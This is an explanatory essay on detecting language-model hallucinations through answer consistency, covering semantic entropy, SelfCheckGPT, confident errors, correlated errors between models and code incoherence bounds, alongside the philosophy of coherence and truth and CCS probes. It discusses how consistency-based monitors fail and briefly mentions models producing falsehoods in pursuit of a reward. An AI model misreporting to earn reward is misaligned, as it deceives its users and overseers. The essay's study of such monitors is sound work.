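The choice of version matters when the new passages don't mention a detail. The version that checks for support treats the detail as suspect even if it is true. The NLI version checks for contradiction instead, but it discards the "neither" verdict, so it scores an unmentioned detail using the two remaining labels, which don't fit.

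Manakul and colleagues tested SelfCheckGPT on 238 Wikipedia-style passages by GPT-3. Annotators judged 1,908 sentences and found some false information in 73% of them. SelfCheckGPT detected these sentences considerably better than GPT-3's own token probabilities did, as measured by the area under the precision–recall curve. Token probabilities scored 83 out of 100 on this measure, where random scoring would get 73, the base rate of false sentences. Because the test set contained so many errors, we can infer little from this result about how many false alarms the method would raise on mostly true text.

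### Semantic entropy

Two answers can differ in wording and still agree. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and others introduced in 2023, measures how much repeated answers to one question vary in meaning. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) developed the measure further.

1. Ask the model the same question several times. The researchers used ten answers for most tests.
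2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, as judged by an NLI model or a general-purpose language model. "Paris" and "It's Paris" go into one group.
3. Add the probabilities of the answers in each group to get a probability for each meaning. If the provider withholds token probabilities, use the share of samples in each group.
4. Compute the entropy over the groups:

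semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

where p(c) is the probability of meaning c.

Suppose a model answers a question about someone's birthplace ten times, and five answers mean Portland, three mean Denver and two mean Boston. Then

semantic entropy = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.347 + 0.361 + 0.322 ≈ 1.03 nats

A nat is the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural. The table gives other possible outcomes.

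| Ten answers to one question | Semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
| Ten different cities | 2.30 |
| Five, three and two for three cities | 1.03 |
| Nine for one city, one for another | 0.33 |
| Ten for the right city | 0 |
| Ten for the same wrong city | 0 |

The formula depends on the sizes of the groups, not on which group is right. With a 5/3/2 split, a user who sees "Portland" and a user who sees "Boston" get the same warning, though at most one of those answers is correct. Semantic entropy therefore describes how reliably the model answers a question, but doesn't identify which of the sampled answers to believe.

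Farquhar and colleagues claim to detect only confabulations, their term for hallucinations that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answers change with irrelevant details such as the random seed used in sampling. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes names the right variant of the protein KRAS, G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D. The researchers exclude errors that a model makes consistently because it learned a misconception from its training data, falsehoods it produces in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning. In a University of Oxford announcement (2024), Farquhar said that the method won't catch consistent mistakes and that the most dangerous failures are confident and systematic.

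The main tests used five sets of questions and six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 across the 30 combinations, compared with 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for ordinary entropy (which ignores meaning), and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the models' activations.

These figures count every wrong answer as an error to detect, including those the model gives consistently, so Farquhar and colleagues regard them as a lower bound on how well their method detects confabulations. They also infer that confabulations are a principal category of error, because the trained classifier could in theory detect other kinds of error and still did worse than their method. That inference is weak, because the classifier may just have been poorly trained, and its score doesn't show how many errors were consistent.

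For longer text, the researchers had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and split them into 150 factual claims. A language model then wrote questions that each claim might answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. The researchers used questions rather than regenerating each sentence because a new sentence might change the subject, for example from the person's profession to their family. The average semantic entropy over a claim's questions distinguished false claims from true ones better than asking the model directly whether the claim was true.

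### What a changed answer reveals

A monitor can also change the request instead of repeating it. In *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression*, Joo, Min and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3 each question twice, the second time with the answer already begun with a phrase such as "It must be" or "I am not sure but it could be". Right answers stayed the same 83% to 90% of the time, depending on the phrase and the question set, and wrong answers only 33% to 48% of the time. Phrases expressing certainty and doubt gave similar results.

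This is good evidence that disagreement goes with error, but it also shows that agreement is a much weaker sign of accuracy. GPT-3 correctly answered about 35% of 1,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions often require combining several facts. The reported rates for "It must be" imply the following numbers.

| After "It must be" | First answer right | First answer wrong | Share wrong |
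|---|---|---|---|
| Answer changed | 60 | 439 | 88% |
| Answer stayed the same | 286 | 215 | 43% |

A changed answer was almost always a sign that the first one was wrong, but more than two in five unchanged answers were wrong too. Joo and colleagues found that, among the unchanged answers, the change in the answer's token probability barely separated right from wrong in most cases (AUROC near 0.5). The entropy of further samples did better.

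They then turned the comparison into a score and tested it on 5,949 questions from HotpotQA and 3,610 from NQ-open, whose questions come from real Google searches.

| AUROC for GPT-3's answers | HotpotQA | NQ-open |
|---|---|---|
| Second answer after "It must be" | 0.746 | 0.723 |
| Second answer after "I am not sure but it could be" | 0.727 | 0.741 |
| Token probability | 0.739 | 0.680 |
| SelfCheckGPT, NLI version | 0.730 | 0.681 |
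| Semantic entropy | 0.665 | 0.638 |

One extra request did about as well as the sampling methods on HotpotQA and better on NQ-open. But on HotpotQA the best phrase beat plain token probability by only 0.007, and a different phrase was best on each set. Semantic entropy had the lowest score here and the highest in the *Nature* study. One likely reason is that the *Nature* study tested sentence-length answers, where wording varies a lot and grouping by meaning helps most. The ranking of these methods evidently depends on the model, the type of answer and the sampling procedure. GPT-3 is an old model, so the exact percentages may not apply to current ones.

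### Errors made with high certainty

Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) studied errors that a model makes with high certainty even though it can give the right answer. Their paper, *HACK* (hallucinations along certainty and knowledge axes), tested open models from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families on questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

To test whether a model "has the knowledge", the researchers asked it each question six times, with three worked examples in the prompt. The model generated one answer by choosing the most probable token at each step and five by random sampling. The researchers counted a fact as known if all six answers exactly matched the reference answer and as unknown if none did, and they excluded the remaining 3% to 5% of questions. For Llama-3.1-8B, 66% of the answers in TriviaQA and 31% of those in Natural Questions counted as known.

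They then asked the known questions again with different introductions. Some were worded like an ordinary user's request for help, and others included instructions to be accurate. Between 4% and 14% of the answers were now wrong, depending on the model, the question set and the introduction. Llama, for example, had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal but switched to the Arctic fox when told to be truthful and meticulously accurate.

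To check the knowledge test, the researchers steered the models' activations towards those typical of right answers. On TriviaQA, this corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known facts and 5% to 7% of those on unknown facts. The difference supports the distinction between the two kinds of error, although steering left most of both uncorrected.

The researchers measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, by that token's lead in probability over the next most likely one, and by semantic entropy. For each measure, they set the cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 9% and 43% of the errors on known facts counted as certain. Among the versions tuned to follow instructions, 15% to 31% of these errors counted as certain by semantic entropy alone.

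These percentages cover only errors on questions that the model could answer. Even 43% of a 14% error rate is about 6% of those questions. But the study leaves out facts that the model never learned or learned wrongly, where an ingrained mistake could also produce confident, repeated errors.

Some overlap is also inevitable, because no cut-off separates right from wrong perfectly. Simhi and colleagues therefore tested whether high-certainty errors recurred on the same questions under different introductions. They used Jaccard similarity, which is the number of questions two sets share divided by the number of distinct questions across both. On Natural Questions, with certainty measured by semantic entropy, the similarity was 0.13 to 0.27 for high-certainty errors and 0.04 to 0.10 for random samples of errors. High-certainty errors therefore recurred more than chance would produce, but most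 of them differed from one introduction to another.

Users therefore have a reason to reword a question instead of repeating it. In this study, the model had answered each of these questions correctly six times under another prompt, so comparing its answers under the two prompts would have exposed the error. Ten samples under the bad prompt might all have given the same wrong answer.

*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, tested three monitors on such errors. Each withholds an answer if the model seems uncertain. All three let a substantial share of the errors through, and the one based on how much sampled answers varied did worst. The researchers had first removed synonyms and other near-matches of the right answer, which made up 10% to 45% of the apparent errors. Of the remaining errors, 10% to 40% were still above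 the certainty cut-off, so the finding probably isn't due to correct answers being marked wrong. A Gemma model with 27 billion parameters made its errors with at least as much certainty as one with 9 billion.

### Unanimous wrong answers in newer models

Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, tested whether repeated answers help with more recent models. They gave 100 TriviaQA questions to DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model answered each question and stated its confidence, rated that answer in a separate request, and then answered three more times. The agreement score is the share of new answers that matched the original.

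| AUROC | DeepSeek Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.956 | 0.937 |
| P(True) | 0.920 | 0.959 |
| Agreement with three more answers | 0.765 | 0.790 |
| Average of stated confidence and agreement | 0.973 | 0.926 |

Measuring agreement took three more requests than asking for stated confidence, and it ranked the answers much worse. Averaging the two measures slightly improved results for one model and slightly worsened them for the other, but neither change was statistically reliable.

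All three additional answers supported four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Claude's eight. One of the repeated errors credited something to the wrong boxer, and another gave a wrong origin for the ambulance. Such errors cap what the agreement score can achieve. An error with full agreement can at best tie with a right answer, which earns half credit in the AUROC. With four such errors out of nine, the highest possible AUROC is

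(5 × 1 + 4 × 0.5) / 9 = 0.778

DeepSeek's score of 0.765 is almost at this ceiling, so nearly all of its shortfall came from unanimous errors. Claude scored 0.790 against a ceiling of 0.875, and its shortfall also came from right answers that the new samples didn't fully match.

More samples would break some of these ties. If a model gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time, three new answers all repeat it in 73% of cases and ten do so in 35%. But if it gives the wrong answer 99% of the time, ten new answers all repeat it in 90% of cases.

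Meyer and colleagues compared answers as standardised strings of text instead of grouping them by meaning, so their result does not test semantic entropy. This matching rule probably made agreement look like a worse sign of accuracy than it is. When they used the same rule to mark answers, it rejected "Hazell" where the expected answer was "James Hazell", and two correct answers that differed in this way could also have counted as disagreement.

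The researchers also checked every answer that the program had marked wrong. They changed four of DeepSeek's and three of Claude's to right, and dropped a question about the origin of French fries because the answer is disputed. These changes left 99 questions and raised measured accuracy from 86% to 91% for DeepSeek and from 88% to 92% for Claude. The researchers did not recheck answers marked right, so they would have missed a wrong answer that happened to match the reference.

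Four of the nine errors repeated. With so few errors, that is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 14% to 79%. The study shows that recent models still make unanimous errors, but estimating how common they are would require a much larger study.

### Comparing different models

A second model should help if it makes different mistakes from the first. Joo and colleagues describe a method by Cohen and others in which one model cross-examines another over several turns to expose factual errors.

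HACK offers some evidence that disagreement between models could expose errors. Simhi and colleagues took pairs of models, kept only the questions that both could answer, and compared the questions that each got wrong after the introduction changed. The Jaccard similarity was 0.09 to 0.16, so most of the errors were made by only one model. But the errors were not independent. If two models each got a random 14% of the questions wrong, the highest rate in the study, the expected similarity would be only about 0.08, and at 5% it would be under 0.03.

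These questions also favour the comparison, because both models had the right answer available. Errors are harder to catch this way when the models share a gap in knowledge or a misconception. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random picks among the three wrong options of a four-option question would match only a third of the time. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture made more similar errors, but the more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across developers.

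Models' errors are correlated, so comparing two models' answers misses more errors than it would if their errors were independent. Suppose two models are each wrong on 10% of questions and, when one is wrong, the other is also wrong half the time. If they give the same wrong answer in 60% of the cases where both are wrong, they will agree on a wrong answer for 3% of all questions. If their errors were independent and each model chose at random among three wrong options, the figure would be about 0.3%.

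### Forecasts that have to fit together

A monitor can check forecasts for consistency before anyone knows whether they are right. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, asked models for the probabilities of logically related events and measured how far the answers broke the rules of probability.

One of their measures is the guaranteed profit a bettor could make from a model's probabilities. If a model gives 60% to an event and 60% to its not happening, a bettor can sell it two tickets at 60 cents each, one paying $1 if the event happens and the other paying $1 if it doesn't. The bettor collects $1.20, pays out $1 either way, and keeps 20 cents. Consistent probabilities allow no such profit.

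Paleka and colleagues found that more consistent forecasters tended to have better Brier scores once the outcomes were known. This is among the best evidence for coherence monitors, because the consistency scores were available beforehand. It helps show which forecasters to trust, but not which of their predictions are wrong. A forecaster that gave 50% to every event and 50% to its opposite would pass a check that the two add up to 100%, even though its forecasts would be uninformative. Wang and Stengel-Eskin use distractors to apply the same kind of check to factual questions.

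### Right answers that get flagged

Disagreement implies an error only if the question has a single right answer and the monitor recognises when two answers mean the same thing. If someone asks for the name of a French river and the model says the Seine five times, the Loire three times and the Rhône twice, the semantic entropy is 1.03 nats, as in the birthplace example, but all ten answers are right. Similarly, a model asked an ambiguous question, such as when "the war" ended, may give several dates, each correct for a different war.

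Even when a question is clear, answers that differ in detail can cause false alarms. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. The model sometimes answered 1998 and sometimes 1 October 1998. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the method put them in separate groups and wrongly flagged a true answer. An even split between the two would give an entropy of 0.69 nats, the same as an even split between two incompatible dates. Whether the difference matters depends on why the person is asking, which the grouping rule doesn't take into account.

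Models can also give inconsistent answers about facts that they usually get right. In the experiment by Joo and colleagues, 10% to 17% of right answers changed when the prompt was changed. Simhi and colleagues found many right answers with low certainty, so a cut-off strict enough to catch more of the confident errors would also have flagged more right answers.

### Contradictions that a judge overlooks

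Any monitor that compares meanings needs a judge, usually another language model or an NLI classifier, and the judge also makes mistakes. In one of Joo and colleagues' examples, GPT-3 first answered "Rachel, NV" to a question about what lies south of Groom Lake, then changed its answer to Las Vegas. The classifier scored the two answers as consistent. The first answer matched the reference, so this mistake counted as a success for the monitor.

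Judges can also flag contradictions that aren't there. In another part of their study, Meyer and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 compare 100 biographical claims with Wikipedia articles. It labelled 20 as contradicted, and the researchers overturned 15 of those labels after reading the evidence.

Models can struggle to detect contradictions within a single text, even when a reader would find them obvious. de Langis, Öncel and colleagues (2026), in *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian*, used 25 pairs of short stories, most of them from psychological research on reading. In one pair, Mary orders a cheeseburger in both stories, but in the first she has been a strict vegetarian for ten years and in the second she never worries about her diet. Six open models rated the coherence of each story from 1 to 7, with 30 variations of the prompt. The differences below are calculated from the reported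 averages.

| Model | Coherent version | Contradictory version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.47 | 4.61 | 1.86 |
| Qwen3 8B, with reasoning | 6.17 | 5.00 | 1.17 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 6.21 | 5.53 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.26 | 6.03 | 0.23 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B, with reasoning | 6.17 | 5.97 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6.63 | 6.61 | 0.02 |

Every model gave the contradictory stories an average rating above 4, the middle of the scale. Asking for a simple true-or-false verdict on coherence didn't help. Reasoning sometimes made models find faults that weren't there, as when Qwen3 8B thought it odd that a character exercised before and after his walks. These models are small or old by the standards of 2026, and the stories are few, so a monitor built on a stronger model may do much better. But a developer would need to test the monitor first, since few flags can mean either that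 a text is consistent or that the monitor missed the contradictions.

The models' activations contained more information than their ratings. Probes at the end of the conflicting sentence distinguished the two versions with 80% to 96% accuracy, which fell to 60% to 82% by the end of the story. De Langis and colleagues also tested a third version, in which a friend had overheard people talking about someone else and wrongly concluded that Mary was a vegetarian. The cheeseburger is still surprising in this version, but it no longer contradicts anything. Probes barely distinguished this version from the contradictory one, with accuracies of 41% to 64%. The activations may therefore mainly reflect that an event is unexpected, so a monitor built on them might flag surprising truths along with contradictions.

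## Why can a coherent set of statements be false?

Consistency doesn't prove that any statement in a set is true, although a contradiction proves that at least one is false. Neither "Kalai finished in 2001" nor "Kalai finished in 2002" contradicts itself, but only one is true. Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, points out that a well-composed novel is usually untrue but may be far more coherent than reality.

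If ten answers about someone's birthplace split five, three and two among three cities, at least five are wrong. If all ten give the same city, they are either all right or all wrong, and their agreement doesn't show which.

### Disagreement as a lower limit on error

Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, turned this reasoning into a theorem about programs that language models write. Suppose the task is to return the second-largest number in a list. Let f\* be the correct function, let f₁ and f₂ be two programs sampled independently from the model, and let x be a random input of a typical kind. The theorem concerns two probabilities:

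error: E = P(f₁(x) ≠ f\*(x))

incoherence: I = P(f₁(x) ≠ f₂(x))

Anyone can estimate I by running the programs, but estimating E requires the correct function. The theorem is that I ≤ 2E.

1. If f₁(x) and f₂(x) differ, at least one of them differs from f\*(x), because two outputs that both equal f\*(x) equal each other.
2. The chance that at least one is wrong is no more than the sum of their separate chances of being wrong, so I ≤ E + E = 2E.

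If two sampled programs disagree on 20% of inputs, the model's error rate on that task is therefore at least 10%. The theorem gives no upper limit on the error rate. Suppose the task is to return the second-largest number in a list whose numbers are all different, and the model always writes a program that returns the largest. Any two of its programs agree on every input and both are wrong, so I = 0 and E = 1.

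More testing for disagreement can't establish that a model's programs are correct. Valentin and colleagues show how many comparisons it takes to rule out a given level of incoherence. If I is at least ε, the chance of seeing no disagreement in N fresh comparisons is at most (1 − ε)ᴺ. With ε = 1%, 299 comparisons bring that chance below 5%. A developer who sees no disagreement in 299 comparisons can therefore be fairly sure that the model's programs rarely disagree on this task. The theorem doesn't support the paper's description of the procedure as a way to certify that a model writes correct programs, because E can be high even when I is low.

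### How many faulty tasks disagreement exposed

Valentin and colleagues tested how often agreement goes with correctness by running 16 models on short Python tasks, 426 from MBPP and 164 from HumanEval. For each task, they sampled ten programs from a model and made 1,000 inputs by altering the benchmark's test inputs. They compared the programs' outputs with one another and with those of a reference program.

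On average, disagreement appeared in 69% of the MBPP tasks and 66% of the HumanEval tasks on which a model made errors. The abstract of the published version, *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), describes this as identifying about two-thirds of incorrect programs. But the percentages are of tasks, and a disagreement doesn't show which of the ten programs is wrong.

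The average error rate on MBPP was 19% when no disagreement appeared, compared with 30% for all tasks. On HumanEval, error rates differed widely between models, which the averages don't show.

| Model, on HumanEval | Faulty tasks detected | Error rate, all tasks | Error rate, tasks without disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 21.4% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek-Coder R1 | 75% | 7.2% | 1.8% |
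| GPT-4o | 70% | 9.3% | 4.6% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 30% | 6.3% | 6.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 28% | 6.1% | 5.3% |
| Average of 16 models | 66% | 10.5% | 4.7% |

Agreement among programs was good evidence that they were right for Llama 3.1 8B, but almost none for Claude 4 Opus, whose error rate was nearly the same with or without agreement. The two Claude models made the fewest errors, but accuracy alone doesn't explain the difference. DeepSeek-Coder R1 was nearly as accurate, and disagreement among its programs exposed three quarters of the tasks where it made errors. The Claude models' programs disagreed on less than 1% of inputs, so their errors mostly repeated from one sample to the next.

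More varied samples expose more errors. For GPT-4o on MBPP, raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1, which makes sampling more random, increased the detection rate from 54% to 81%. Some of the increase may come from new errors that the higher temperature caused. Two programs per task exposed 40% of the faulty tasks, ten exposed 72% and fifty exposed 81%, but fifty took about five times as much computation as ten.

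Valentin and colleagues also ranked the models by the share of tasks with any disagreement. This ranking correlated with an error-based ranking at 0.92 on MBPP and 0.94 on HumanEval, and they conclude that it can reliably replace the error-based one. That may hold for these 16 models, but a developer could raise a model's rank by making it repeat its answers. Llama 4 Maverick had the third-lowest average incoherence on MBPP but only the eleventh-lowest error rate.

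### Why the guarantee needs a single correct behaviour

Valentin and colleagues claim that their method never produces false alarms, since E = 0 implies I = 0. This follows only if each input has one correct output. If a task asks for any two numbers in a list that add up to ten, two correct programs can return different pairs. At least one of them would count as wrong under the definitions, because f\* returns only one pair. The same happens if a task description doesn't say what to do with an empty list. The guarantee therefore holds only relative to a reference program that settles every such choice.

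Text adds a second problem, since the judge that compares meanings can make mistakes. Let D be the probability that two answers are both right and still differ in meaning, and let J be the probability that the judge reports a difference between two answers that mean the same. The inequality then becomes

reported disagreement ≤ 2E + D + J

In the earlier example, a model asked to name a French river answers the Seine, the Loire or the Rhône with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. Two answers differ with probability 1 − (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04) = 0.62, but every answer is right, so D accounts for all of the disagreement. If the model instead names three cities as someone's birthplace with the same probabilities, D is zero, and a perfect judge would let a reader infer an error rate of at least 31%. (The probabilities of the individual answers give a stronger limit of 50%, since at most one city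 is right.) A reader therefore can't infer anything about the error rate from the 0.62 without knowing D and J, which both depend on the question.

### Agreeing witnesses

According to coherentism, a belief is justified if it fits into a coherent system of beliefs. Most modern coherentists take coherence to be a sign of truth, not its definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* sets out two classic objections. The first is that coherence is internal to a system, so it's unclear why it should indicate anything about the world outside. The second is that for any coherent system, there could be another that is equally coherent but incompatible with it.

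The American philosopher C. I. Lewis argued in 1946 that "relatively unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story" make that story probable, even if no single report is strong evidence. A false witness could tell any of a huge number of stories, so two false witnesses would rarely tell the same one. Lewis insisted, however, that each report must have some credibility of its own. Laurence BonJour used the same example in 1985 to argue that the reports need none, as long as the witnesses are independent.

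Probability theory settles the dispute in Lewis's favour if independence has its usual meaning. Let A be the story, and let E₁ and E₂ be the events that the first and second witnesses tell it. The witnesses are conditionally independent if, once we know whether A is true, one report doesn't change the probability of the other. Bayes' theorem then gives

P(A | E₁, E₂) / P(not A | E₁, E₂) = [P(A) / P(not A)] × [P(E₁ | A) / P(E₁ | not A)] × [P(E₂ | A) / P(E₂ | not A)]

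If a report has no credibility of its own, the witness is as likely to make it when A is false as when A is true, so the report's likelihood ratio is 1. Multiplying any number of such ratios still gives 1, so the reports don't change the probability of A. Michael Huemer first argued this in 1997, and Olsson gave a more general proof.

A numerical example shows how much depends on the two conditions. Suppose a question has 100 possible answers, all equally likely beforehand. A witness gives the right answer 60% of the time, and the errors spread evenly over the other 99. After one report, the probability that the reported answer is right is

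(0.01 × 0.6) / [0.01 × 0.6 + 0.99 × (0.4/99)] = 0.006 / 0.010 = 60%

If a second, independent witness gives the same answer, it is

(0.01 × 0.6²) / [0.01 × 0.6² + 0.99 × (0.4/99)²] = 0.0036 / 0.003616 = 99.6%

| Evidence | Probability that the answer is right |
|---|---|
| No reports | 1% |
| One report, 60% accurate | 60% |
| Two independent reports that agree | 99.6% |
| A second report that copies the first | 60% |
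| Two independent reports that agree, each at chance | 1% |

A witness who copies the first report repeats it whether it is true or false, so the copy adds no evidence. Witnesses who guess at random name each answer 1% of the time, regardless of the truth. They seldom agree, but when they do, their answer is no more likely to be right than it was before they spoke.

The jump to 99.6% also requires the errors to spread out. If half of all errors fall on one popular wrong answer and the rest spread over the other 98, two independent witnesses will agree on a wrong answer about 4% of the time and on the right one 36% of the time. An answer they agree on then has a 90% chance of being right.

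### Repeated answers as witnesses

The proof requires that, once we know the truth, seeing one report must not change how likely we think the next one is. Repeated answers from one model don't meet this condition, because they all depend on what the model learned. If it has learned the wrong birth year for someone, getting that year once makes it very likely that we will get it again. The answers are independent in another sense, since drawing one doesn't affect the next once the model and the prompt are fixed.

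Accuracy alone therefore doesn't determine how strongly agreement indicates that an answer is correct. Each model below is right 60% of the time on questions with 100 possible answers.

| How the model answers | Right, if two answers agree | Right, if ten answers agree |
|---|---|---|
| On every question, right 60% of the time, with errors spread evenly | 99.6% | Nearly 100% |
| Always right on 60% of questions, always the same wrong answer on the other 40% | 60% | 60% |
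| Always right on 50% of questions, always the same wrong answer on 20%, and right a third of the time on the remaining 30%, with errors spread evenly | 73% | 71% |

In the last row, asking ten times instead of two doesn't help. The extra answers remove questions on which the model varies, including some that it got right twice by luck. On the remaining questions it always gives the same answer, and two in seven of those answers are wrong. A model like the one in the first row would almost never make the unanimous errors that Meyer and colleagues observed.

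### Coherence and the probability of a whole story

Witnesses who agree on one statement are the simplest case of coherence. In a longer text, different statements support one another. Peter Klein and Ted Warfield raised a different objection about this kind of coherence in 1994, and Merricks (1995), in *On Behalf of the Coherentist*, reproduces their example. A detective believes that Mr Dunnit had a motive for a murder and that several witnesses saw him commit it, but another credible witness reports seeing him two hundred miles away at the time. The detective then finds good evidence that Dunnit has an identical twin, whom the last witness mistook for him. This new belief removes the conflict and makes the detective's beliefs more coherent. But it could also be false, so the probability that all the beliefs are true has gone down.

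A text becomes less likely to be entirely true as it adds uncertain claims. If a biography contains 20 claims, each with an independent 97% chance of being true, the chance that all are true is 0.97²⁰, or 54%. Another uncertain claim can make the biography more coherent while lowering that chance further.

Merricks replies that nobody's main aim is an error-free system, which one could achieve by believing almost nothing. He thinks the question should be whether coherence makes a particular belief more likely to be true. The twin makes Dunnit's guilt more probable without making any of the detective's earlier beliefs less probable. *Coherence and truth conducive justification* (1999) also defends BonJour's theory against Klein and Warfield's argument. Luc Bovens and Olsson added in 2002 that the calculation leaves out evidence. They argue that one should compare the probabilities of the two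 sets given the reports behind them, and that a larger, more coherent set can then be more probable than the smaller one.

These replies work for the detective because the evidence for the twin comes from outside the story. A language model could add the twin to a report to explain away a contradiction, and the text would be just as coherent. Without independent evidence that the twin exists, the explanation gives no reason to think Dunnit is guilty.

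### Two impossibility results

Bovens and Stephan Hartmann (2003) and Olsson (2005) asked whether more coherence makes a set of reports more probable when everything else is equal. They assumed conditions that favour coherentism, namely independent witnesses with some individual credibility. Even so, both found that no measure of coherence guarantees this. (Olsson's result sets aside measures that always give two matching reports the same score.)

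Bovens and Hartmann's proof compares two sets of three statements. An invented example shows how it works. Let a₀, a₁, a₂ and a₃ be the prior probabilities that none, one, two or all three statements are false. Suppose a separate witness reports each statement, and let x be the chance that a witness reports a statement if it is false, divided by the chance if it is true. Then

P(all true | reports) = a₀ / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³)

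| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Prior: none false | 5% | 5% |
| Prior: one false | 30% | 20% |
| Prior: two false | 10% | 70% |
| Prior: all three false | 55% | 5% |
| All true, given poor witnesses (x = 0.8) | 7.9% | 7.3% |
| All true, given good witnesses (x = 0.1) | 61% | 65% |

If the witnesses are reliable, two or three false reports together are very unlikely, so the main danger is a single error, which is more common in the first set. With unreliable witnesses, several errors may well occur at once, and that counts more against the second set. A measure of coherence has to rank the sets without using information about the witnesses' reliability. Whichever set it ranks higher, the other set is more probable at some level of reliability.

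Olsson uses two witnesses who name the same suspect to show that more coherent statements can be less likely to be true. Tomoji Shogenji's well-known measure of coherence scores their agreement as 1 divided by the prior probability that the suspect is guilty. A suspect with a prior of 10% gives a coherence of 10, and a suspect with a prior of 50% gives 2. If each witness has a 50% chance of being fully reliable, and otherwise names the suspect with a probability equal to the prior, the probability of guilt after both reports is 93% for the first suspect and 90% for the second. The more coherent reports are then more likely to be true. If each witness has only a 10% chance of being reliable, the probabilities are 33% and 60%, and the order reverses.

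### The coherentists' replies

Some philosophers accept these results and defend a weaker link between coherence and truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes computer simulations by Staffan Angere in which higher coherence went with higher probability in most cases, for almost all the established measures. That would make coherence a fallible sign of truth. Olsson and Stefan Schubert found that, in a standard case, more coherence by some measures makes the sources more likely to be reliable, but Schubert later proved that no measure does this in general. Olsson also treats incoherence as a good reason to consider revising one's beliefs.

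Others reject the assumption that sources are conditionally independent. *Weak bayesian coherentism* (Huemer, 2007) gives a condition, incompatible with that assumption, under which agreement between two sources can raise the probability of what they report, even though neither source is credible alone. Suppose a question has one right answer and 99 wrong ones. There is a 1% chance that two witnesses both know the answer and always give it, and a 99% chance that both always give a wrong answer, each chosen separately at random. A single report is right 1% of the time, the same as a guess. But the witnesses agree on the right answer 1% of the time and on a wrong one 99% × 1/99 = 1% of the time, so if they agree, there is a 50% chance that they are right.

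This may be the best argument for sampling a model repeatedly. The model either learned a fact or didn't, and agreement among its answers suggests it did. But the argument works only if wrong answers vary. If the witnesses in the example always gave the same wrong answer, their agreement would leave the probability at 1%.

*Reconciling probability theory and coherentism* (Duddy, 2014) shows that the proof against BonJour doesn't apply when testimonies agree on incidental details. If two strangers name the same thief and both mention a green umbrella, the umbrella suggests they saw the same event. Two answers from one model could share such a detail simply because they came from the same training data.

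The Stanford Encyclopedia notes a drawback of these replies. They give up conditional independence, a standard tool in philosophy and computer science, which separates coherentism from the usual ways of applying probability. Another strategy is to hold more things equal in the comparison, but enough such conditions would make coherence a sign of truth by definition.

### Consistency inside the model

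Researchers who look for consistency in a model's activations face the same problem. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns et al., 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a probe to find knowledge in the activations without labels showing which statements are true.

1. Turn each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
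2. Record the model's activations for both texts, and rescale each group to remove the average difference between texts that end in "Yes" and texts that end in "No".
3. Train a probe that converts the activations for the two texts into probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true, by minimising

loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

averaged over all the questions. The first term is small if the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second keeps the probe from giving 50% to everything. Burns and others expected few features other than knowledge to meet these conditions.

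*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that a probe trained for consistency can reach the lowest possible loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, the probe could give "yes" a probability (p⁺) of 1 and "no" a probability (p⁻) of 0 when a question has an even number of letters, and the reverse when it has an odd number. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller one is always 0, so the loss is 0, even though the probe's answers depend only on the number of letters. A second theorem shows that, under a slightly corrected version of the loss, any probe can be transformed into one that gives arbitrary answers with the same loss.

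These theorems show only that such probes can exist, so the researchers ran experiments to see whether training finds them and whether a simple probe can represent them. In one experiment, they added the word "Banana" to a random half of a set of film review prompts and "Shed" to the others. Probes for Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, had classified the original reviews well as positive or negative. With the extra words, their accuracy fell to 50%, and many CCS probes separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. When a prompt instead included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes tracked her opinion rather than the review.

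In a subtler test, the prompt described Alice as always giving wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism, but didn't include her answer to the question. For texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, then gave the answer Alice would give. Two simpler methods that ignore consistency kept high accuracy in this test.

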